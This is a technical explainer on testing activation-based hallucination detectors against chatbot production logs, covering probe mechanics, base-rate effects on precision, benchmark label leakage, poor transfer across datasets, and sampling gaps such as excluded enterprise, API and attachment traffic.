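# Testing Activation-Based Hallucination Detectors on Production Logs, and the Sampling Biases Involved

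## How activation-based detectors work and why they are tested on production logs

Large language models sometimes write false statements, called hallucinations, such as a wrong date or a reference to an invented court case or paper. A hallucination detector is a separate program, usually far smaller than the model, that tries to identify them. Activation-based detectors use activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes the text, so they need no web search.

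Most published tests of these detectors use questions that researchers wrote or collected for the purpose. Someone who runs a chatbot wants to know how many errors a detector will catch in that chatbot's answers to its own users, and how often it will raise a false alarm. An evaluator can estimate both by drawing test examples from the production log, the stored record of exchanges between real users and a deployed system. But nobody can check a whole log by hand, and the choice of which answers to check can change the measured error rates substantially.

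### Two kinds of error

A hallucination is a statement in a model's answer that is false, or that the supplied source or conversation does not support. The definition has two parts because a checker needs different evidence for each. If a user pastes in a lease with a sixty-day notice period, asks how long the period is, and the model answers "thirty days", a checker can catch the error by reading the lease. If the user asks what year a law took effect and attaches no document, the checker has to look up the date in an outside source.

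A summary can be faithful to its source but false, if it repeats a newspaper's mistake, or true but unsupported by its source, if it adds a correct fact that the article doesn't contain. Researchers often call errors that contradict the input "intrinsic" and statements that the input does not support "extrinsic". *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) classifies plain factual mistakes as extrinsic.

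Detectors tend to specialise in one kind of error. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) built a detector for errors about the world and state that it does not target contradictions of a supplied source. *Grounding Probes* (2026) addresses such contradictions in summaries, answers to questions and texts written from data. The logs of a general-purpose assistant contain both kinds of error, so the evaluator has to decide which kind to test for before labelling begins.

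### Activations and the linear probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. The model's layers update this list in turn, and the model predicts the next token from the last layer's output. The intermediate lists are called activations, or hidden states. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers, so it produces 16,000 of these lists for a 500-token answer.

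A probe is a small classifier trained on activations. The simplest kind is linear. It turns the activation h of one token at one layer into a score p:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The probe has one weight in w for every number in h. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant b to get z. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), then maps z to a score between 0 and 1. For example, a z of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and −2 becomes 0.12. Training adjusts w and b until labelled hallucinations score high and text without hallucinations scores low, but doesn't change the language model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the detector consists of 4,097 numbers, which are the 4,096 weights in w and the constant b.

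The vector w defines one direction in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the probe works to the extent that hallucinated and sound tokens sit at different points along it. Interpretability research gives some reason to expect such a direction. Researchers have found directions that track whether a model knows about a given person or place, and, as Obeso and colleagues note, these directions also affect whether the model tries to answer or abstains.

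Probes began as a diagnostic tool for finding out what information a frozen network holds and at which layer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how later work turned them into live monitors, largely because they need so little computation. Semantic entropy, the main alternative that also needs no outside evidence, has the model answer the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and treats a wide spread as a warning sign. Generating the extra answers multiplies the computation needed for each question. In *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, Han, Band and colleagues (2025) got comparable detection from a single answer with up to 100 times less computation, on models of up to 405 billion parameters.

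A designer still has to choose which token's activations to read. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) gives the whole answer one score, taken either just before the answer begins or near its end. A single score suits a one-line reply, but it does little to help a reader find one invented name in a page of text.

### The entity probe of Obeso and colleagues

Obeso and colleagues score every token. Their probe reads a layer 95% of the way through the model, which in Llama-3.1-8B is layer 30 of 32. (Aiersilan, who scores whole answers, found the strongest signal near the middle layers of that model.) They want to catch hallucinated entities, meaning people, organisations, places, dates and citations. An entity usually covers several tokens, and its score is the highest among its tokens. Taking the maximum makes sense because the error is often in only one part of the entity. In "born in 2002",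 for example, perhaps only the final digits are wrong, and averaging over the phrase would dilute their scores.

Early in training, the probe is penalized for each wrongly scored token. Later, the weight shifts to a penalty on the highest token score in each entity. Tokens inside entities count ten times as much as other tokens, because the many harmless words around them would otherwise dominate. The training set held about 25,000 answers, most of them long texts in which a language model with web search had labelled the entities.

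A stronger version adds low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small trainable matrices in the layers below the probe. The adapters raise the scores. Unlike the plain linear probe, however, they change the model's computation and possibly its text, so this version needs an extra penalty to keep the model close to its original behaviour.

The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model of the same family. The first number in each cell is the AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a random hallucinated example above a random sound one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The second is the share of hallucinated examples the detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 10% of the sound ones.

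| Test set | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.71 / 39% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.90 / 72% |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.60 / 26% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.91 / 71% |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.81 / 55% | 0.95 / 86% | 0.98 / 95% |
| MATH (worked solutions) | 0.79 / 40% | 0.86 / 69% | 0.88 / 65% |

On long text, the probes clearly outperform the other methods and find roughly 67% to 70% of the hallucinated entities. Obeso and colleagues still call the probe's reliability insufficient for production use. In one trial, the system stopped and declined to answer whenever a token's score crossed a threshold. Meaningfully reducing hallucinations this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

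### Whether newer probes have overtaken it

Later work reports higher numbers, but none of it uses the same model, prompts and labels. The closest comparison is *Features as Rewards*, by Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) from the interpretability company Goodfire. They took their prompts from LongFact++, the enlarged prompt set that Obeso and colleagues had released, and trained probes on Gemma-3-12B. One probe locates entities, and a second predicts whether each one is hallucinated, using activations from the whole entity at two layers. The second probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out data. When it ran on entities that the first probe had located, with a threshold fixed in advance, 85 to 88% of the flags were correct and the system caught 56 to 61% of the hallucinations. This is probably an advance, but its size is hard to tell because a different language model supplied the labels.

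Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear formula with a small neural network. They report an AUROC of 0.95 on LongFact, against 0.90 for a linear probe on the same model. However, they score tokens, while Obeso and colleagues score entities. Liang and Wang's table also lists accuracies identical to the AUROCs to four decimal places, which is very unlikely for two different measures, so the result deserves little weight.

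Studies disagree on whether more complex probes help. In Aiersilan's tests, a small neural network never beat the linear probe by more than 0.01. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, found gains of 0.05 to 0.10 over their best linear method. This might be because Aiersilan fed the models prewritten right and wrong answers, whereas Bhandari and colleagues had the models write their own and balanced the labels so that cues such as answer length did not predict correctness. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compares several recent detectors on four short-answer question sets, and even there their ranking changes from set to set.

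*Detection Without Correction* (2026) finds that simple measures of a model's confidence in its own output beat activation probes at every model size above 410 million parameters. The result seems to depend on the kind of text. Using Llama-3.1-8B, Obeso and colleagues also found that a plain confidence measure beat their linear probe on short trivia answers (0.94 to 0.92), but the probe did better on long answers (0.85 to 0.74).

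### Recall, precision and the base rate

A hypothetical log of 100,000 answers shows what such scores mean in practice. The base rate, or share of answers containing a hallucination, is 5%. A detector scores each answer and flags those above a threshold. It flags 70% of the answers with hallucinations and 10% of those without, which is close to the entity probe's performance on entities.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
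|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 3,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
| Sound | 9,500 | 85,500 | 95,000 |
| Total | 13,000 | 87,000 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, here 3,500 of 5,000, or 70%. The false positive rate is the share of sound answers that it flags, 9,500 of 95,000, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated, 3,500 of 13,000, or 27%. A reviewer checking the flagged answers would therefore find nearly three false alarms for every hallucination, and the detector misses another 1,500 hallucinations. Accuracy is not a useful guide here, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 95% of the answers correctly, compared with 89% for this one.

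Precision comes out so low because sound answers outnumber hallucinated ones nineteen to one. With recall r, false positive rate f and base rate π,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

The same detector's precision rises to 88% at a base rate of 50% and falls to 7% at a base rate of 1%.

AUROC does not depend on the base rate. In the example, there are 475 million ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a sound one, and an AUROC of 0.90 means that the detector ranks the two correctly in 90% of those pairs. Because AUROC covers all thresholds at once, it is useful for comparing detectors but a poor guide to performance at any one threshold. In the MATH row above, for example, adapters raise AUROC slightly but lower recall at a 10% false positive rate.

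All these ratios also depend on what the evaluator counts. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) defines precision and recall over tokens, Obeso and colleagues count entities, and the example counts answers, so a ratio measured in one unit does not apply to another. The long answers that Prasad and colleagues collected contain about 65 checkable entities each, of which about 42 are supported. If a detector had an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each supported entity, about 99% of such answers would contain at least one false flag. Independence is surely too strong an assumption, but a rule that flags an answer whenever any entity is flagged would still need a far stricter threshold for each entity.

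### What a production log contains and lacks

Production logs vary by operator, but a typical record includes the user's message, the earlier turns of the conversation, the system prompt, any retrieved documents, the text of the answer, the time, and the model version. Some logs also include a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from the user.

The record does not show whether an answer is true or false, so someone has to check afterwards. Checking 100,000 answers this way would be too expensive.

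Production logs usually lack the activations too. The software that serves language models at scale gives outside code access to the final scores for the next token but not to the hidden states (Khatri, 2026, *Undercurrent*). Undercurrent is a library that gets around this limit and runs probes on live requests, but even its logs keep only the shape and number format of each activation, not the values. Storage is one likely reason. At two bytes per number, a single layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes up about 8 kilobytes per token. For 100,000 answers of 500 tokens each, that is about 400 gigabytes, compared with perhaps 200 megabytes for the text. An evaluator who wants to test a probe on old answers therefore has to recompute the activations.

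### Why evaluators would use logs anyway

Production logs contain questions that people actually asked, which can be quite unlike research prompts. Obeso and colleagues ended each long-form prompt with a request for "as many specific details and examples as possible", and Prasad and colleagues did much the same, partly so that the model would give specifics instead of hedging. Few users write like that. The training data for probes that monitor deployed models is also almost always synthetic, according to *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026).

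Probes don't generalize well across data sets. Bhandari and colleagues trained theirs on one set of trivia questions and tested them on two other question sets, where the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found no detector that was consistently best across data sets, and argues that this supports the view that detectors rely on cues specific to each set. A probe that has learned such a cue will score well when the test data contains it, but production traffic may not contain it.

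The errors in a production log are also ones the deployed model made itself, without anyone provoking them. Aiersilan's probes scored between 0.90 and 1.00, but they were tested on wrong answers that came with the benchmark, which the models only read. The test didn't measure whether a model's activations look the same when it produces an error itself, which is what an operator cares about.

A detector's precision also depends on the base rate, which is how often hallucinations occur in the data. Half of Aiersilan's examples are wrong by design. In the test set that *Grounding Probes* uses, 34.9% of answers contain a hallucination, and Prasad and colleagues found 22.9% of their nearly five million entities unsupported. An operator whose rate is lower will see worse precision from the same detector. The Goodfire system has 85% precision and 56% recall. If about 23% of the entities it saw were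 unsupported, those figures imply a false positive rate near 3%. With the same recall and false positive rate, precision would drop to about 50% if only 5% of entities were unsupported. An operator can estimate their own base rate from a random sample of the log.

Nobody seems to have published a test of a hallucination probe on a company's private production logs. Two searches of the preprint server arXiv in December 2026 found none. The searches would have missed a test described only on a company's website, and a company may well have run one without publishing the results. Some projects come close. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from Ant Group's AI security lab, adds a running hallucination score to standard serving software and supplies probes for 29 open models, with hallucination labels from public data sets. Khatri's library can attach a probe to live traffic but comes without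 trained probes. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) includes deployment data in its corpus, but its probes detect harmful requests and harmful assistance, not false statements.

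## What curated test sets hide

Many curated test sets, meaning examples that researchers wrote, provoked or collected for testing, include the correct answers. This saves fact-checking, and anyone can download the sets to compare a new detector with older ones. But the way researchers build these sets can raise a detector's score for reasons that have little to do with hallucination. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues listed the properties such a test set should have and found no existing set with all of them.

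### When the text contains the answer key

In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) tested 22 detection methods on six public test sets, using twelve open models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran all 22 methods only on Llama-3.3-70B. For the other eleven models, they ran a handful of methods on two of the sets.

Four of the test sets reportedly supply both a correct and a false answer to each question. ChatGPT generated the pairs in HaluEval, a set of general questions. The model under test reads a prepared text containing both answers instead of answering the question itself, and the detector scores the model's activations.

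Suppose a test example asks which country hosted the 1998 football World Cup. The prepared text gives the correct answer, "France", and the detector must then classify a new answer, either "France" or "Brazil", as right or wrong. A language model's activations at each token depend on all the earlier tokens, so they can reflect whether the new answer repeats the one already given. A probe trained on a few hundred such examples can learn to detect this repetition, and will then classify both answers correctly even if the model could not have answered the question itself. Machine-learning researchers call this label leakage, because the input contains information about the label (here, right or wrong). Prompts in real conversations rarely contain the correct answer, so this cue is usually missing.

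Prepared answers can leak the label in another way, even when the model processes only one at a time. If the false answers tend to be longer or more elaborate than the correct ones, a probe can learn to recognise the style. Aiersilan's tests used prewritten answers, so they ran at least this risk.

To measure how well false answers can be detected from the text alone, Hussain and Kantarcioglu built a control that doesn't use a language model. It counts the words in two answers, gives rare words more weight, and calculates how similar the weighted counts are. On HaluEval this control reached an AUROC of 0.98. The printed formula compares the false answer with the correct one, so it would give both answers the same score. The code presumably compares each answer with the correct one instead. If so, the result shows how well simple word matching works when the correct answer is available, and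 a probe can use the same method only if the prompt also contains the correct answer.

The table gives the AUROC on Llama-3.3-70B for the control and two probes. SAPLMA (2023) is a linear probe that reads the last token at one layer. DRIFT, Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own design, averages the activations over the answer at four upper layers, takes the differences between every pair of layers, and passes the resulting 49,164 numbers to a linear classifier.

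| Test set | Both answers in the prompt | Text-only control | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | yes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| MedHallu (medical questions) | yes | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | yes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Legal (questions about court cases) | yes | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| RAGTruth (answers based on supplied documents) | no | none | 0.47 | 0.46 |
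| HaluBench (questions from several fields) | no | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The best evidence for a leak is a rerun of DRIFT on HaluEval. When the model wrote its own answers, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.62. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the rerun also replaced ChatGPT's invented errors with the model's own, which may be harder to detect. Either way, an operator who relied on the 0.96 from prepared answers would have greatly overestimated how well DRIFT detects the model's own errors.

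The leak did not help every detector, though. Even with the answer key in the prompt, 15 of the 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.58 on HaluEval, and only six exceeded 0.85. Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that most established detectors fail. Their versions may also be weaker than the originals, because they reimplemented several methods and ran all the models at reduced numerical precision.

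The paper is inconsistent in several places. According to the text, every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, and none beats chance. But in the main results table, a method that measures how much activations vary across repeated answers scores 0.78, and another scores 0.39. DRIFT's score on HaluEval is 0.96, 0.91 and 0.64 in three different tables. The paper describes TruthfulQA as a set with prepared answers in one place and as a set with free answers in another.

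The paper's figures for the control also conflict. One diagram puts it near 0.50 on the two sets with free-form answers, while the main table lists 0.77 for HaluBench and nothing for RAGTruth. The paper reports its best evidence of real detection on HaluBench. A control score of 0.77 suggests that right and wrong answers there still differ in wording. By the paper's reasoning, only DRIFT's lead of about 0.14 over the control counts as a signal from inside the model.

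The HaluEval result probably holds despite these problems, because the mechanism is simple and the drop is large. The claim that no detector works on RAGTruth is much less certain, and scores on that set also depend on which model's activations the tester reads.

### When the question predicts the error

In some test sets, a classifier can predict the labels from the questions alone. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, trained a classifier to predict which questions Llama-3-8B would get wrong, using only a small text encoder's encodings of the questions. The classifier reached AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.83 on six question sets, even though the encoder has only 22.7 million parameters, contains little knowledge and has no access to Llama.

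Some of the cues are easy to identify. A model that is good at science and bad at history will make most of its errors on history questions, so the topic predicts errors. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right, so the form of the question predicts errors too. Other cues come from faulty answer keys. If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a probe can learn that questions about people's fields are often labeled "hallucinated".

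Scoring answers by their word overlap with a reference creates similar false errors on a larger scale. In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues replaced a popular overlap measure with one closer to human judgement, and the performance of several established detectors dropped by up to 45.9%.

Seo and colleagues then removed the topic cue from ParaRel, one of the sets, by splitting its questions so that no topic appeared in both the training and the test data. The encoder's score fell from 0.83 to 0.58, and the score of a probe on Llama's activations fell from 0.89 to 0.70. Much of the probe's original score therefore came from recognising topics. But its lead over the encoder grew from 0.06 to 0.13, which suggests that it also detects something about the model's own knowledge. These probes read the activations before the model begins its answer, and a detector that also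 reads the answer may depend less on the question.

In RAGTruth, the task is a similar cue. The dataset mixes three tasks: answering questions from documents, summarising news, and turning structured data into prose. According to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, human annotators found hallucinations in 86% of Llama-2-7B's answers on the data task, but in only 52% of its answers to questions and 46% of its summaries. A rule that flags all of the answers on the data task and no others gets an AUROC of 0.71. SAPLMA gets 0.70 on the same dataset. ReDeEP, a more elaborate detector that tracks how much the model draws on the supplied text, gets 0.73 to 0.75.

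A probe can easily learn this rule because the prompts for the data task are in JSON, a format full of braces and quotation marks. A linear probe on the last layer separated those prompts from the others perfectly. ReDeEP's scores also drop when each task is evaluated separately, to 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on the data task. On the data task, the detector ranks answers in the wrong order more often than in the right one.

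Topic and task can be useful cues in practice. If a deployed model makes most of its mistakes on history, a detector that flags history answers will catch more errors than chance. But it will also flag correct history answers, and its precision will change whenever users start asking about something else. An evaluator with a labelled sample from a log can check whether a detector relies on these cues by computing AUROC separately within each topic or task.

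### Prompts that invite errors

The instructions researchers give the model also distort test sets. Obeso and colleagues added a request from LongFact to their long-form prompts, asking for specific details such as names, numbers, locations and dates. They describe the resulting answers as "hallucination-rich", which they wanted because a probe can't learn from a few scattered errors.

The questions are also unusual. A language model wrote most of the prompts in LongFact++, the enlarged set. It listed 1,000 narrow topics, such as the molecular mechanisms of viral DNA replication in herpesviruses, and wrote 20 questions about each. About 1,000 other prompts request references throughout the answer. For the legal prompts, the researchers chose famous court cases because the models often refused to discuss obscure ones. They also removed explicit refusals from the answers to the biography prompts.

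All of this makes sense for collecting training data, but in a test it raises the share of wrong entities and may also change the kinds of errors that appear. When a user asks when a treaty came into force, the model only has to give one date. A model told to give as many dates as possible will eventually run out of ones it can get right and start making them up. A probe may or may not detect these invented dates more easily than an isolated error the model makes with confidence. A direct check would be to run the same questions with and without the instruction and compare the probe's recall at a fixed threshold.

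For the short questions, Obeso and colleagues used a different filter. They had the model answer each TriviaQA question five times, kept only those it got right every time or wrong every time, and balanced the two groups. This gives clean labels but removes every question the model gets right only some of the time. Those questions are probably the hardest for a probe, and a production log contains plenty of them, but the AUROC of 0.98 on TriviaQA was measured without them.

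Obeso and colleagues' results on HealthBench are the best evidence that their entity probe does not depend on these choices. OpenAI's researchers assembled this set of medical conversations, and the probe was not trained on it. The plain linear probe did as well on it as on LongFact. But Obeso and colleagues left out multi-turn conversations, conversations in other languages, and refusals, all of which an ordinary log would include.

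### Hallucination probes on unfamiliar data

Leaky labels and unusual prompts would matter less if probes carried over well from one kind of data to another. For hallucination, the direct tests are mostly discouraging. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, researchers at Samsung trained probes on RAGTruth and then tested them on SQuAD, a set of questions about supplied passages. Both sets ask the model to stick to a source, so the change is not extreme. The scores for Llama-2-7B were nonetheless close to chance:

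| Detector | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| SAPLMA | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Random forest on activations | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| ReDeEP | 0.73 | 0.52 |

Transfer between tasks within RAGTruth was no better. A linear probe trained on one of the three tasks and tested on another had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.56. This fits the idea that the 0.80 in the table came largely from telling the tasks apart.

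Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran a similar experiment with DRIFT. When trained on HaluBench, DRIFT scored 0.80 on that set and 0.52 on RAGTruth. When trained on RAGTruth, it scored 0.31 on HaluBench, well below chance. These results deserve less weight than the Samsung results because they come from the same table in which DRIFT scores only 0.64 on HaluEval.

Obeso and colleagues found a milder, one-sided loss. On short trivia answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below probes trained on trivia. But on long answers, probes trained on trivia stayed about 0.10 below probes trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they had. A detector developed on short questions is therefore likely to underperform on a chatbot that writes long replies.

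### Probes for other targets on real traffic

None of these experiments used text from a deployed product. For that, the published evidence concerns targets other than hallucination.

Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes a 2025 project to detect personal data. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, wanted to filter names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses out of the messages users send to its AI agent. For privacy reasons, Goodfire had no access to Rakuten's production data and trained the detectors entirely on synthetic text. The detectors were probes that read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, which ran alongside the main model and processed the same messages.

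Goodfire compared probes trained on raw activations with probes trained on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Both groups included attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. For comparison, Goodfire also trained DeBERTa, a small language model, to do the same task directly from the text.

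The detectors then faced three test distributions, in English and Japanese:

- synthetic messages of the same kind as the training data
- a mixture of those and new synthetic messages that imitated the formatting of production data and the proportions of its categories
- real production messages, which varied more in format and length and contained a different mix of personal data

Goodfire focused on recall, because a missed address was worse than a false alarm. Probes on raw activations lost the most recall between synthetic and real messages. Attention probes lost less, and sparse-autoencoder probes lost the least. The small text model matched the sparse-autoencoder probes when a detector had to find the exact boundaries of each item, and beat them when finding half of an item was enough. Rakuten deployed the sparse-autoencoder probes.

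The advantage of sparse-autoencoder probes over raw-activation probes may not carry over to hallucination detection. It surprised Goodfire, since earlier studies had mostly found no such advantage, and raw activations did better on English text alone. In the Samsung experiments, a sparse-autoencoder probe trained on RAGTruth scored 0.48 on SQuAD, no better than the other probes. The method of testing on real messages does carry over, because results on the synthetic messages would not have shown how much recall the raw-activation probes would lose on real ones.

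*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* shows how badly longer inputs can hurt a probe. Google trained most of the paper's probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on very long prompts made by surrounding a request with computer code. A linear probe that averages over all tokens missed 14% of the short attacks and 99% of the long ones, presumably because the harmless code outweighed the few tokens that mattered. A probe that relied on the highest-scoring tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. With so many tokens, some will score high by chance. Hallucination detectors that use the maximum score in an answer run the same risk on long answers, although Google's long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, far more than most answers contain.

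The most encouraging result comes from McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes on conversations written by GPT-4o to detect when a bad answer could do serious harm, such as in a conversation about a medical problem or an investment. The mean AUROC stayed above 0.91 on six outside data sets, which included medical dialogues, posts about mental health and attempts to provoke harmful answers.

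The data that McKenzie and colleagues call "real-world" differs from a production log in several ways. All six sets are public collections, and one is synthetic. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data. The researchers dropped every example with an uncertain label or a GPT-4o rating between 4 and 7 on a ten-point scale of stakes, then balanced each set so that half the examples were high-stakes. Human annotators who checked the labels broadly agreed with them, but dropping the ambiguous cases makes the task easier.

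The results look worse at a strict threshold. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best prompted or fine-tuned language model caught 55%. If one conversation in a hundred were high-stakes, about 70% of the probe's flags would be false alarms.

### What could explain the difference

McKenzie and colleagues' probes probably did so much better on new data than the hallucination probes mainly because of what they were detecting. The words of a conversation usually show whether it concerns a medical emergency, but they seldom show whether a date is right. To detect a false date, a probe needs some trace of what the model knows, and that trace may take different forms in a summary and in a trivia answer. Language models that read only the text detect both high stakes and personal data at least as well as the probes, which suggests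 that the text carries most of the information needed to detect them.

Probes can still fail when their targets are visible, however. Phone numbers are about as visible as a target can be, but the raw-activation probes at Rakuten still lost recall. McKenzie and colleagues also found that single words could make their probe misclassify text. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not after they removed the word "emergency".

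Training data also matters. McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for examples with varied tone, length and language, and removed those in which a few telltale words revealed the label. The Samsung probes were trained on three tasks, and the task alone predicted much of the label. The entity probe of Obeso and colleagues, which kept its score on HealthBench, was trained mostly on long answers on many subjects. But the same procedure labelled both its training answers and the HealthBench answers, so the definition of a hallucination stayed the same when the topic changed. Definitions often vary between public data sets, so part of a probe's apparent failure on a new one may come from differences in what counts as an error.

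The choice of metric may also hide some of the drop in performance. If every score falls by the same amount on new data, the ranking of examples and the AUROC stay the same, but fewer hallucinations cross the operator's preset threshold, so recall falls. McKenzie and colleagues report mainly AUROC, while Goodfire reports recall, so the two results may conflict less than they seem to. A test on a production log should measure recall and the false positive rate at the threshold the operator intends to use.

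Further training on a small amount of data from the new setting can improve a probe. McKenzie and colleagues continued training their probes on examples from four of the outside data sets, and as few as 32 examples improved the results. With more examples, the probes outperformed the best prompted language model. An operator could do the same with labelled answers from a log, as long as they don't test the probe on the answers used to train it.

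## Which traffic a log stands for

A sample from a log represents only the traffic that reached the log. Operators usually want to know about a wider set of traffic, such as every answer their assistant will give over the next few months. If the two differ, labelling more answers from the same log won't correct for the difference. So before sampling any answers, the evaluator should write down the target traffic and compare it with what the log holds. The target traffic is the set of real exchanges whose error rates the test should estimate.

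### Writing down the target

A usable description includes the product, the model version, the languages, the period and the unit of analysis. The table gives an example for an invented company.

| | Target traffic | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Website, phone app and business accounts | Website and phone app only |
| Model version | The current model and system prompt | The current version and its predecessor, which wrote 40% of the answers |
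| Languages | All, about 60% English | All, but with personal names removed from the English text |
| Period | The next three months | The last 30 days |
| Unit | Answers, each counted once | Conversations of 1 to 200 answers |

The evaluator can fix some of these mismatches. A probe reads the activations of one model, so the evaluator can drop the predecessor's answers from the test. The missing business accounts are harder to correct for, because nothing else in the log can substitute for them. Servers usually count every request for billing or capacity planning, even when they don't keep the text. Comparing those counts with the log by product, language and day shows how much traffic is missing, but not how often the missing answers were wrong.

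Counting conversations rather than users can change the result a great deal. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) counted requests for fiction in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Fiction made up 34% of the 573,453 English conversations, but only 7.1% when they kept one conversation per user. Only 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations.

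Suppose that 10% of the other conversations contain a hallucination and that none of the stories do, since a story's invented names aren't false statements. The hallucination rate is then 6.6% if every conversation counts once and 9.3% if every user counts once. Someone planning how many reviewers to hire needs the per-conversation rate, because reviewers see all the traffic, while the per-user rate is better for estimating what an ordinary user encounters. Fiction may also affect the false positive rate, because an entity probe trained on factual text could well flag invented characters.

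### How much a gap can matter

Let c be the share of the target traffic that the log covers, π_L the hallucination rate in the log, and π_M the rate in the missing traffic. The rate in the whole target is

π = cπ_L + (1 − c)π_M,

and the log's rate differs from it by

π_L − π = (1 − c)(π_L − π_M).

The error is therefore large only if much of the traffic is missing and the missing traffic is quite different from the logged traffic. If the log covers 80% of the target traffic and 5% of the logged answers contain a hallucination, the true rate could be between 4% (if no missing answers contain one) and 24% (if all of them do). The upper end is implausible. If the evaluator can argue that the missing answers are at most twice as likely to contain a hallucination as the logged ones, the range narrows to between 4% and 6%.

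Missing traffic can shift recall more than it shifts the hallucination rate, because its effect on recall depends on its share of the hallucinations. In the same example, if the missing fifth of the traffic has a 10% hallucination rate, it contains a third of all the hallucinations. If the detector catches 70% of the hallucinations in the log but only 50% of those in the missing traffic, its recall on the target traffic is 63%.

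### What a real log leaves out

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used ChatGPT logs to forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave. They worked inside the company, yet a good deal of its traffic was off limits or unusable. They included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out:

- Temporary Chats, a mode that keeps conversations out of the user's history
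- conversations by OpenAI employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses
- the API, through which other companies' software sends requests
- Codex, OpenAI's coding agent
- all conversations with file attachments, which their software could not process

Williams and colleagues also studied only "Thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. They acknowledge that their estimates best represent "this filtered slice of production traffic". They list the exclusions but don't report what share of traffic each one removes or compare included with excluded conversations. An evaluator who lacks this information has to reason about the exclusions' likely effects.

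People who handle client files or patient records have more reason than most to refuse data use. Their questions may concern case law or drug doses, and if the model gets those wrong more often than everyday questions, the log understates the hallucination rate. The log could instead overstate the rate, since some people who refuse may use the assistant mostly to rewrite emails. Temporary chats probably contain more questions about health, money and relationships than the stored history does, so a detector that does badly on medical answers would look better on the log than it is. Testers could partly correct for these gaps by recruiting a small group of these users who agree to share their conversations, although people who agree may differ from those who don't.

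**Business and API customers** often write their own system prompts and supply their own documents, so hallucinations in their traffic are more likely to contradict a source than to be mistakes about the world. A probe trained on one kind may miss the other. API traffic can also be very repetitive, with one template sent thousands of times. If the detector wrongly flags the answers to that template, its false positive rate for the whole service could jump. Leaving out employees, on the other hand, probably brings the log closer to the traffic it is meant to represent, because employees spend part of their time testing the product.

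**Attachments.** OpenAI's sample excludes chats with uploaded files, so it omits a tenant who uploads a lease but includes one who pastes the same lease into the chat. This exclusion removes many of the answers that a checker could compare with a supplied document. It also removes many of the longest inputs, on which some probes do far worse, as Google found with its cyberattack probes. This may be the most damaging gap on the list for a detector of unsupported statements.

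**Deleted chats.** Many services remove a conversation from the log when the user deletes it. If people delete chats because the answer was useless, the log will contain too few hallucinations. If they delete them for privacy, the effect resembles that of temporary chats. An operator can reduce the problem by sampling soon after the conversations take place, if its privacy rules allow this and it still honours later deletions.

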